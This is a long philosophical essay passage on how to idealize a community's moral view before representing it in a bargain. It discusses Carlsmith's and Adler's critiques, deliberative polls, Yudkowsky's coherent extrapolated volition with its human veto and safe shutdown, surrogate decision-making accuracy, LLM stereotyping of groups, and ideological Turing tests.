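Forethought expects the differences to grow with further reflection. Two people who start in the same place and walk in directions that differ by 10 degrees will be 1.7 meters apart after 10 meters and about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. By analogy, today's broad agreement on morality may show only that nobody has reflected for very long.

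The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws people's moral views together as they reflect. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, their views might converge. Forethought grants that agreement is more likely in that case, though people who come to believe the truth may not act on it. It is less optimistic if there are no such truths and the outcome of each person's reflection depends only on her own starting point.

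Even people who reach the same moral theory may disagree about what to do. Forethought imagines two people who both become classical utilitarians and so want as much happiness as possible. They still have to settle what happiness is, which kinds of brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. Forethought calls these open choices free parameters, and argues that shared human preferences provide far too little guidance for people to settle them all the same way.

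A community that agrees on everything it now discusses may still hold a view that could be idealized in many ways. How much this matters depends on what is being bargained over. People who think that well-being is pleasure and people who think it is getting what one wants both value good health, since health helps with either. Their advisors could agree on malaria nets today, but they might want entirely different things if they had the technology to fill a galaxy with whatever they valued most.

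### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was long drawn to the idea that idealized attitudes determine value, argues that there is a deeper problem than lack of agreement. He compares people with an imaginary robot programmed with a single goal, making paperclips. Its programmers could give it more knowledge and check that its goal had stayed the same. Human values are not written down anywhere in this way, and if the theory defines a person's values as whatever a procedure produces, nobody can test whether the procedure has preserved them.

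Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learned that it would convert her too would call the change brainwashing, though she would call it insight after reading the novel. If full information includes reading the novel, this theory implies that her real values are already egoistic.

An ideal advisor theory needs some way to determine which procedures count as idealization, and Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate. Full information doesn't settle how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, and having it might require a mind the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with such a mind that prefers an incomprehensible pattern of light and tiny machines to a world of happy puppies, and can't explain why in terms he would understand. He doubts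 that there is a fact about whether this creature has seen further than he has or gone astray.

Relying on the person's meta-preferences to choose the idealization procedure is also problematic. They conflict with one another and may be mistaken, and it is unclear why they should overrule the rest of what she cares about. Appealing to the wishes she would have after idealization is circular, since the procedure has to be chosen before anyone can learn what those wishes are. Her later approval of the procedure is not reassuring either, since the hypnotic scripture would also produce someone who approves of it. Any stopping point also seems arbitrary, such as giving the final say to ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years rather than to a hundred copies.

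Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that idealization can be useful even if it is vague, because very different procedures might still agree on a great deal. It is hard to imagine any plausible idealized version of an ordinary person who wants above all to eat bricks or torture cats, so idealization can rule out some values even if it doesn't identify a single correct set. In a bargain, this supports using idealization to reject an absurd reading of a view more than it supports using it to choose between reasonable ones.

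Carlsmith also criticizes the theory for encouraging an attitude he calls passive. A person who always tries to do what her ideal self would do treats her values as something to discover. But her ideal self would have no more ideal self to consult, so at some point a person has to decide what to stand for. She can take her possible selves seriously as advisors and still reject one that turns out to be a monster.

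Choosing an idealization procedure may be easier for a community than for an individual, because many communities have explicit rules for revising their beliefs. Catholics have councils and popes, and the Latter-day Saints had a prophet and a conference that accepted his statement. An idealizer could follow these rules instead of inventing its own. But members often disagree about the rules, as the Catholic theologians and the Catholics in Pew's surveys seem to.

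The criticism of passivity is more serious when someone else does the idealizing. A woman who decides what she stands for at least decides for herself. If an idealizer reaches a point where the adherents' view could develop in more than one direction and picks one, the idealizer makes a choice that belonged to the adherents. Describing this choice as a discovery about what they would have concluded makes it harder for them to object.

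### When the advisors disagree

Correcting even a single fact can split a community. Suppose some nature lovers want to keep species from dying out and others want places that people leave alone. Today they all favor wild land, and a survey would find one view. Then they learn that a rare flower survives only where rangers clear the scrub. Those who care about species now prefer managed land, while those who care about untouched places still prefer wild land. Neither group has made a mistake, and no single idealized version of the community's view represents both groups.

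Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would eventually agree, because a rational desire needs a justification that others can also recognize as one. In reply, Adler gives the example of two equally well-informed people, one of whom prefers Renaissance painting and the other modern painting. Each can justify her preference by saying that it fits the aesthetic values she has had since childhood, and each can see that the other's justification is just as good. A person could defend a moral preference for equality in the same way. Smith's conclusion follows if rationality excludes justifications that refer to oneself, but Adler thinks it is reasonable to deny that it excludes them.

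Adler then asks what could count as morally better if the advisors disagree. He proposes several conditions, including these:

- If every advisor strictly prefers one option to another, it is better.
- If every advisor thinks one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
- Every advisor counts equally.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

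Adler also requires the ranking to be consistent, so that if wild land is better than managed land and managed land is better than settled land, wild land is better than settled land. He proves that if there are more than two options and the advisors might hold any combination of rankings, only one rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, meets all the conditions. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every advisor thinks so. If two advisors rank a pair in opposite ways, neither option is better, nor are they equally good.

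Majority voting fails because it can go in a circle. Suppose that three advisors rank the land uses as follows, from best to worst:

| Advisor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wild | Managed | Settled |
| 2 | Managed | Settled | Wild |
| 3 | Settled | Wild | Managed |

Two of the three prefer wild land to managed land, two prefer managed to settled, and two prefer settled to wild. Under the Unanimity Rule, no use is better than any other.

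If only the first two advisors spoke for the nature view, the rule would rank managed land above settled land but leave wild land unranked. The Nash rule could not use this incomplete ranking. The organizer would have to give the two advisors separate seats or use the strength of their preferences as well as the order, which Adler's conditions exclude.

Adler counts every advisor equally because he holds that the advisors' preferences determine what is better or worse. If their preferences were only evidence of what is better, he notes, some advisors might be more expert than others and deserve more weight. An organizer who includes a view in the bargain because it might be true can therefore listen more closely to its most careful adherents, but one who includes it for fairness has less justification for doing so.

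Adler mentions another option for those who think that moral truth is relative to a community, which is to say that a group counts as a community, for this purpose, only if its idealized members would agree. Applied to a bargain, this would mean that the nature lovers had two views all along and should have two seats. To weight those seats, the organizer would need to know how many adherents would end up on each side. A survey can measure what people think about wild land now, and perhaps how they would react to news about a rare flower, but not how they would divide over arguments nobody has yet made.

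## Who carries out the idealization

The most direct way to find out how nature lovers would divide over a new argument is to let them hear it and talk it over, in which case they would idealize their own view. An organizer could also leave the work to the community's teachers, outside philosophers, the designers of an automatic procedure, or AI advisors, and each might produce a different version of the view.

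### The adherents themselves

Immanuel Kant asked each person to act only on principles that she could will everyone to follow. Jürgen Habermas (1998) argues that she cannot carry out this test in her own head, because she has to look at the principle from everyone else's perspective, and this calls for a discussion among all those concerned.

Habermas's demand applies to rules that bind everybody, so nature lovers could not meet it without including the people who want to settle the land in their discussion. But his reasoning also suggests that adherents should idealize their view together, because someone who thinks alone about what her love of forests implies can easily miss how the view looks to a nature lover who lives beside a forest.

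*Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* quotes Habermas's principle that only those norms are valid that "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of everyone affected. The words "or could meet" weaken the demand for real discussion. Every actual discussion falls short of Habermas's conditions, under which anyone may join, anyone may question any claim, and nobody is under pressure. So a theorist can always object that a better discussion would have ended differently, and then someone has to work out how it would have ended.

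Bargaining also gives people a reason to argue in bad faith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas distinguishes action that aims at agreement based on reasons from strategic action, which aims at influencing others to get what one wants. If nature lovers know that their discussion will set the numbers in their seat, those who care most about wild land have a motive to exaggerate, even among friends. Holding the discussion before anyone knows what the bargain will be about would help.

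Deliberative polls show how organized discussion affects opinions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas, having already rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. They discussed five issues in moderated groups of about 13, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another, and then rated the proposals again. An advisory committee of people with different views had checked the briefing materials for balance. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

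Many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals, and the two parties' averages moved closer together on 20 of these. Republicans shifted by about 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats did the same on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

Ten months later, most of the movement had disappeared. The table gives the participants' average position on the 26 proposals, where 0 is the most liberal and 10 the most conservative.

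| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear entirely. The weekend did have a lasting effect on whom people intended to vote for and on how they voted a year later. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement.

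They don't think the reversion undermines the poll's purpose. Participants went back to their usual friends and media and forgot much of what they had heard, so their opinions at the end of the weekend are the better guide to what the public thinks after hearing both sides. This is a fair answer if a view is represented in the bargain because it might be true, since forgetting a good argument is no reason to reject its conclusion. It works less well for a lasting deal, which would bind people who no longer held the opinions it was based on.

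Later polls have also found changes. In June 2025, Stanford researchers brought together a representative sample of Pennsylvania's registered voters. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports that participants' opinions shifted on issues from immigration to health care, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that they also became more confident in American democracy.

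An average can hide how a group's opinions changed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) separately measures whether people moved relative to one another, whether the whole group became more or less spread out, and whether people with extreme opinions became more moderate. If the nature lovers who want no human presence softened their views and the mildest ones hardened theirs, the community's average might stay the same even though its members agreed much more.

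When adherents discuss their view together, they hear the arguments themselves, so nobody has to guess how they would react, and they can recognize the result as their own. But a weekend of discussion covers only the lower steps of the ladder of corrections, and the people who agree to take part may be unusually open to persuasion. Whoever writes the briefing may also influence the result, since nature lovers who read mainly about starving deer may reach different conclusions from those who read mainly about ancient forests.

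A community's view might also become more or less extreme depending on who takes part in the discussion. The Dallas organizers assigned people to groups at random, so most groups would have included members of both parties. Nature lovers who met on their own would lack that mixture and might push one another toward the extreme, as Dryzek and Niemeyer warn.

### The community's teachers

Many communities already have people whose job is to work out what their shared view implies. Popes issue letters, councils settle disputes, and scholars apply old texts to new questions. These teachers know the sources of the view far better than most adherents, and can spend years on a problem that a weekend poll would cover in 90 minutes. Adherents who defer to them have also accepted their authority in advance, which they have not done for any outsider.

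Having a community's teachers idealize its moral view works only where the community has such teachers and still listens to them. Nature lovers have no central moral authority, and most American Catholics disagree with the pope about contraception.

Teachers can also give way to outside pressure. Forethought counts Woodruff's revelation against polygamy as an example and calls its timing convenient. Whatever caused the revision, most members of his church now disapprove of polygamy, so the revised view is the one its adherents hold. A recorder who interviewed them today would find no sign that it had ever been in dispute.

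Other examples in Forethought's list make it harder to treat pressure as proof of a bad revision. Many countries gave up slavery because Britain pushed them to, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing a war. Few people would want to reverse these changes. An organizer who includes a view in the bargain because it might be true could accept such a revision. One who wants to treat the adherents fairly has more reason to ask whether they would have made the change without the pressure.

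### Outside philosophers and modelers

Outsiders can work from a record of the view, as Rethink Priorities' researchers did with the worldviews in their Moral Parliament Tool. They can remove factual errors, look for contradictions, and test the result against cases the adherents never considered. Philosophers have practice at this and can publish each step so that others can check it. An outsider may also notice an assumption that all the adherents take for granted.

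Oesterheld points out that people's preferences evolved piecemeal as tools for survival and reproduction, and there is no reason to expect people to understand them by introspection any better than they understand their own digestion. An outsider who turns a community's statements into one tidy theory may therefore be adding structure that was never there. Philosophers are also no less prone than other people to the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found.

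In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a helpful friend who idealizes another person should go no further than the point where that person would readily agree. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. His reasons are that people are bad at predicting what others would come to think and too fond of interfering in their lives "for their own good". He allows exceptions, such as parents and children.

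Under this rule, an outsider could tell nature lovers that rare birds thrive on managed land and record their new opinion, but could not decide for them that fifty years of thought would reconcile them to towns. This would prevent most of what makes idealization controversial, but also some corrections that adherents would eventually be grateful for.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently powerful AI would need different rules. He proposed that its programmers give it the goal of fulfilling the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. This is roughly what people would want under better conditions, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

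He explains "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. The AI would start from detailed knowledge of people's minds and extend, or extrapolate, their wishes in four directions:

- People would know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
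- They would think faster, and also better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They would be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition.
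- They would have grown up further together. People form their views through contact with others, so the AI should model that contact instead of imagining each person thinking alone in a padded cell.

The AI should also count only the desires that people would want it to count.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for the ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle means the person's wishes conflict, as when she would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance the result would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and at a long distance it would baffle her.

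He calls these measures ad hoc, but his notion of distance is better than adding up how far an idealizer has moved a view's numbers. Telling nature lovers that a rare species survives in towns might change their numbers a great deal, yet the distance would still be short because the explanation takes a minute.

The AI would act only where people's volitions cohere, meaning that many people strongly and clearly agree and few strongly object. The strength and clarity of a preference count along with the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also thought that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that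 may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop instead of guessing.

By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that these rules about agreement belonged in the AI's starting instructions, because they could make the instructions too hard to improve. He described CEV as a first step, meant to ask what arrangement humanity would want in its place.

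Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would not directly represent one party in a bargain, because it merges everyone's wishes into one result. An organizer could apply it to the adherents of a single view, but would still need utilities for the Nash rule where the adherents' wishes diverge, and CEV deliberately gives no answer there. An organizer could more easily adopt CEV's caution about idealized selves that are far removed from the actual people, by letting a heavily idealized version of a view object to an outcome but not demand one.

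*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that extrapolation replaces people's values instead of clarifying them. A hunter who wants to feed his tribe might learn so much in the process that he ends up caring about poverty in a distant country, and someone who already knows how a film ends no longer wants to watch it. One reader replied that the extrapolated person is asked what her earlier self should have, not what she wants for herself, and people often recommend films they don't want to see again. This answers the film example, and it works like Railton's advice from A+ to A. The hunter is a harder case, because his more educated self might sincerely advise him to care less about his tribe.

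### Keeping the designers' morality out

Yudkowsky fixed only a procedure mainly because he did not trust programmers, including himself, to choose the content. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also saw programmers as ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test his plan, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a powerful AI and asked what he would advise them to do. He would not want them to write in their own morality, so he concluded that he should not write in his.

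People may also find it easier to agree on a procedure than on its results. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, but they could agree to program the scientific method and let the AI work out the answer.

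The scientists can rely on the method because they share it and expect it to lead to the truth, but parties to a moral bargain may do neither. Yudkowsky admitted that the designers would still have influence, since different starting definitions of volition might settle into different end points, each best by its own standard. He was willing to accept this as long as people ended up in a world that was good to live in. But parties bargaining over one piece of land may care very much which end point they get.

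The designers must also decide whether anyone may look at the result before it takes effect. Arbital illustrates the choice with ancient Greeks who build a machine to extrapolate their values. If they look at the result, they might be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. If they refuse to look, an undetected error in the design might turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky expects any good future to shock people today. Americans from 1800 would have been appalled by much in the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

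His tentative solution was a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He compared this to an off switch, which he allowed, and ruled out a steering wheel. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different definition, but he suggested a limit of about three tries. Choosing among three results gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and sixteen would give them 4 bits.

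This is very little influence over the whole future of humanity, but it could be decisive in a small bargain. For example, if three definitions of the nature lovers' volition would lead to wild, managed and settled land respectively, a judge with two vetoes could pick the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Arbital both take seriously the possibility that most people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might, for example, allow the torture of artificial beings. Arbital suggests a check in several steps:

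1. The AI works out the extrapolated wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It also works out those of the people who contributed to the project, and these may approve or reject the first result but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI removes the parts of people's extrapolated thinking that would ignore others' wishes if they had unchecked power, and the contributors vote again.
4. If they reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely.

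Removing the programmers' present opinions reduces the temptation to cheat. But the contributors' votes are also extrapolated, so an error in the extrapolation method could affect the result and the check on it in the same way.

### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to include all living people. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, argues instead for a small group of distinguished people and suggests winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. It says that scanning seven billion brains might be impossible and that many people would refuse. Laureates might also be less likely than the average person to approve of cruelty. They are similar to one another, so their wishes would conflict less, and refined values would not get lost among cruder ones. The essay concedes that strangers would settle on "everyone" more naturally than on any smaller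 group, and that a few people might all fall under the influence of one ideology.

Readers noted that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, which the procedure would give everyone anyway. One suggested the Pope and the Dalai Lama instead. Others thought laureates were a likely choice but a bad one, and one of them preferred a random sample or volunteers. The argument from similarity is also weak, because any group can reach agreement by leaving out the people who would disagree.

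Yudkowsky objects that a procedure can't simply look for the wisest people, because it needs someone's idea of wisdom to find them. If the programmers supply that idea, he argues, they take over the world by proxy. Nobody would want al-Qaeda's programmers to choose the wise. The essay replies that we can judge al-Qaeda's choice to be worse than including all of humanity, and a choice of Nobel laureates to be better. Much of the dispute is about how far people should trust such judgments about their own side. On fairness, the essay argues that excluding most people matters little compared with the joy and suffering at stake, though the people excluded might not agree.

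Arbital defends "everyone now alive" as a simple boundary. If animals or the dead ought to be included, the extrapolated selves of the living can decide to include them, whereas wrongly including them at the start might be permanent. The dead also can't protest being left out. One commenter replied that the boundary is far from obvious, since the rich could ask for weights based on influence and people with many children could ask for weight for future generations.

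The same dispute arises within a single view. An organizer could extrapolate the views of all living Catholics, only those who go to Mass, or the whole church through the centuries. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the organizer has a reason to leave out the dead, since they can't protest. But that is a poor reason if Catholicism is represented because it might be true, since Aquinas may have understood it better than anyone alive.

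### AI advisors

Each adherent could instead ask an AI for help. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay, expect advanced AI to reason about ethics better than any human and to find arguments people might never have thought of. Each person could run billions of simulations of her own reflection, from different starting points and lasting millions of years. AI also seems well suited to correcting factual mistakes and what Moorhouse and MacAskill call transparent errors in reasoning, which a person recognizes as soon as someone points them out.

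But they doubt that this would bring people together, because people might rely on different advisors, whose makers had trained them differently and given them different personalities. Two nature lovers who agree today could consult two such advisors and end up with views that have little in common, even if neither advisor made a mistake. Discussion among the adherents might have kept their views closer, but people who each consult an advisor alone may not hear one another's reasons.

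People might also choose advisors who won't challenge them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with the way politicians pick advisors who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist could ask for reflection that takes environmentalism for granted. The result might still be useful in a bargain, because she would recognize it and stand by it. But it would only elaborate the view she started with, and would give little evidence of whether that view could survive serious criticism.

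An organizer could give everyone the same advisor, which would remove the differences that come from training. It would also give whoever trained the advisor influence over every seat.

### Following each party's wishes

Another option is to let the adherents choose their idealizer. Oesterheld proposes following people's meta-preferences, which can cover who makes the changes as well as which changes are allowed. Some communities might name their own teachers, and others might refuse AI advice. Oesterheld's reason for following meta-preferences is that people who idealize others as those others would wish can expect the same in return. Parties to a bargain on Earth could write this reciprocity into their agreement, so that neither side chooses the idealizer for the other's view.

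One difficulty is learning what the meta-preferences are. Most people have probably never wondered who should revise their moral views, so they may make up an answer when asked. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing or senseless, or would not expect such reflection to change their views. Someone who expects no change has little reason to care who does the revising, and may choose carelessly.

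The other difficulty is that meta-preferences may need correcting too. Suppose nature lovers name a famous ecologist without knowing that a property developer pays her. Their choice rests on a factual mistake, and the organizer can tell them about the payments and let them choose again.

One of Yudkowsky's variations is harder. Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this point muddled. A community could be in the same position if it let only its elders revise its view, refused to discuss what should happen if someone bribed them, and would be furious to learn that someone had.

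Correcting such a wish requires some standard for a better one. Letting people's wiser selves define wisdom would be circular, so Yudkowsky suggests starting with plainer improvements. The idealizer asks what people would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, lets that version of them guide the next round, and tracks how far each version has moved from the actual people. The answers might eventually stop changing. But someone has to run the first round before the people have chosen an idealizer, so the organizer would have to choose one for them.

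## How idealizers remake a view in their own image, and how to check

Whoever the organizer chooses will probably know the arguments for one side better than those for the other, and Oesterheld warns that this can bias an idealization. People know the arguments for their own position best and find them the most convincing. If they knew equally strong arguments for another position, they would probably have adopted it already. So an idealizer who asks what her rivals would think after hearing all the good arguments will mostly imagine them hearing the arguments for her own view.

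Suppose there are ten good arguments for leaving nature alone and ten for helping wild animals, all equally strong. A nature lover knows eight of the arguments on her own side and three on the other, and a welfare advocate has the opposite mix. Each predicts the other's view by imagining them weighing all the arguments the predictor knows. The nature lover concludes, by 8 to 3, that the welfare advocate would come to favor wild places, and the welfare advocate concludes, by the same margin, that the nature lover would come to favor intervention. Someone who knew all twenty arguments would find them evenly balanced, though neither person has lied or made a logical error.

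People who want to be fair to a view they reject can still remake it in their own image. They often try to state it in its strongest form, which debaters call a steel man, but a welfare advocate may think the strongest form of the nature view is the one that pays most attention to animals' wellbeing. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on argumentation, uses the term "iron man" for the fallacy of rebuilding an opponent's arguments in a stronger form when that is inappropriate.

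### Deep ecology in both directions

Oesterheld uses himself as his main example. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, but he thinks many people would judge nature quite differently if they understood Darwinian evolution and the suffering of wild animals. He is therefore tempted to presume that deep ecologists, if they were rational, would support intervening in nature or even destroying habitats.

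Oesterheld then imagines environmentalists idealizing his view. They might decide that he had never really contemplated the natural world, and that if he did, he would stop seeing it as a tragedy. They would then believe they were serving his idealized interests when they lobbied to leave nature untouched, or even to spread it to other planets. He admits that enough time in beautiful landscapes might convince him that nature is beautiful. But he might not accept this as a legitimate idealization, because it would reinforce one side's case without adding new arguments or a balanced picture.

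An environmentalist could make the same complaint about him. Learning about starvation and parasites gives people new information, but so does learning how a forest works. Hours of footage of dying deer could also sway someone's feelings by wearing them down, just as hours among old trees could.

Oesterheld's last example is a mother who reasons that everyone's idealized values would put her son ahead of all other children, because anyone who spent as much time with him as she has would feel as she does. Her prediction may be true, but any other mother could use the same method to reach an incompatible conclusion about her own child. An idealizer can therefore go wrong by choosing which experience people should have, even with no false beliefs about how they would react to it.

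### People who speak for others

Researchers can't check an idealized view against what its adherents would conclude under ideal conditions, because adherents never reach those conditions. But they have often compared what people say on others' behalf with what those others say for themselves.

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence. When a patient can't communicate, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient named, who should decide as the patient would have. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) is a systematic review of how well surrogates do this, and Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarize its results in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). In 16 studies, patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in various hypothetical situations,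 and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes did not make surrogates more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate is at least 1 percent, and does not want it if the chance is lower. On the scenarios where they could compare the two methods, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent.

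Part of the explanation may be that surrogates project their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they would themselves. This is not necessarily a mistake, since couples often do agree. But *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes and still could not entirely put their own aside. Discussing end-of-life wishes with the patient may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. In the evidence that *I Wish I Knew* reviews, surrogates who have had that discussion differ mainly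 in being less likely to say they don't know.

Surrogates usually know the person well and have no rival moral view to promote, yet they are wrong about a third of the time on a narrow question. Someone who idealizes an opposing view has a harder question to answer and more of a stake in the answer. But an idealizer can read what adherents have written and question thousands of them, while a surrogate has to guess one person's private wishes. The 68 percent figure also measures how often surrogates are right, not how often they err toward their own preferences.

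In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) gave 2,212 American visitors to a research website a questionnaire about five moral concerns: harm, fairness, group loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Each visitor completed four of six versions, which asked for their own answers or for those of a "typical liberal" or a "typical conservative".

The participants knew that liberals care more about harm and fairness and conservatives more about the other three, but they exaggerated the difference. On a six-point scale, they put the two sides an average of 1.41 points apart, when the actual gap was 0.57. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives in the sample were only 0.98 apart. The largest errors came from liberals who underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. People also exaggerated their own side's views, and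 moderates held much the same stereotypes. The participants were not a representative sample, but a comparison with answers from a national sample of 1,001 people also showed exaggeration.

This study is closer to the idealizer's task because it concerns moral views, but its participants exaggerated the differences between the two sides, whereas surrogates seem to overestimate how much other people resemble them. An idealizer can make both errors in turn. A welfare advocate who wrongly believes that nature lovers care nothing for animals' pain will think their view badly needs correcting, and will correct it toward her own. Exaggeration can do harm even without that correction. In the land example, understating how much nature lovers value managed land can leave both sides worse off.

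Language models make similar mistakes when they stand in for groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic traits of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the people's. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69 percent. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) found that for some groups, including people with impaired vision, models from 2023 wrote more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. These models were given little more than a label. An idealizer could also give a model the adherents' own words, which may help to some extent. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*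 (2026), five of seven models exaggerated the differences between groups when they worked from a demographic profile, but only two did when they worked from dialogue. All seven still made people within a group too much alike.

### Swapping places

Oesterheld's examples suggest a check that any party can use. Someone who idealizes a rival's view can ask whether she would accept the result if the rival idealized hers by the same procedure. Opponents in a bargain on Earth can test this by actually idealizing each other's views.

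The swap detects any procedure whose result depends on who runs it. The mother would not agree that enough time with another woman's son should make her prefer him to her own. In the land example, the same kind of idealizing produced towns when a welfare sympathizer did it and wilderness when a nature lover did it, and neither would accept the other's version.

Asking whether people would let a rival apply their own procedure to them misses procedures that treat everyone alike and still favor one side. A welfare advocate might propose that both parties vividly picture the pain of a starving deer, and she would happily let a nature lover put her through it. So the rival needs to choose what the parties picture, as well as carry out the procedure. A person's answer also proves little about whether the procedure is fair. She may reject a fair correction because she can't bear to be wrong, or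 accept any procedure because she is confident it will vindicate her.

### Blind judgment by adherents

Another check is to show adherents an unsigned description of their view and ask whether one of them could have written it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this called the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. The online post *The Ideological Turing Test* quotes his offer to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal.

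Econlib describes an early experiment of this kind from 1972, in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. They then showed the statements to a second group. Hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

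Recent results are more encouraging. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in the UK for arguments on both sides of veganism, Brexit or Covid vaccination. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing who had written them. An opponent's imitation passed if people on the side it supported agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with arguments from their own side. About 54 percent of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism. People who spent more time researching the topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

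The pass rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Non-vegans rated even other non-vegans' arguments only 4.49 out of 7, so vegans could easily match them, and 71 percent of the vegans' imitations passed. When Brand and colleagues counted only clear agreement as a pass, the figure dropped to 32 percent. They also rewrote the arguments in the first person and removed insults before the rating, which probably helped the imitators.

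Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, with half pretending to belong to the other party. When 746 other people guessed which statements were real, they did no better than chance, even about their own party. A statistical program got about 70 percent right, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in ways that readers missed. Views on other issues may be harder to fake. Experimental History reports that when Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked partisans for the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, they were not good at impersonating the other side.

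People who exaggerate their opponents' values on a questionnaire can still write statements that fool those opponents, perhaps because a short statement can give the right reasons without showing how much weight each carries. A real conservative and an impostor might both write that they value tradition, and only the questionnaire would show that the impostor underestimates how much conservatives also care about harm. So an idealizer could pass the written test and still enter badly wrong numbers, which is another reason to have adherents judge sample trade-offs as well as prose.

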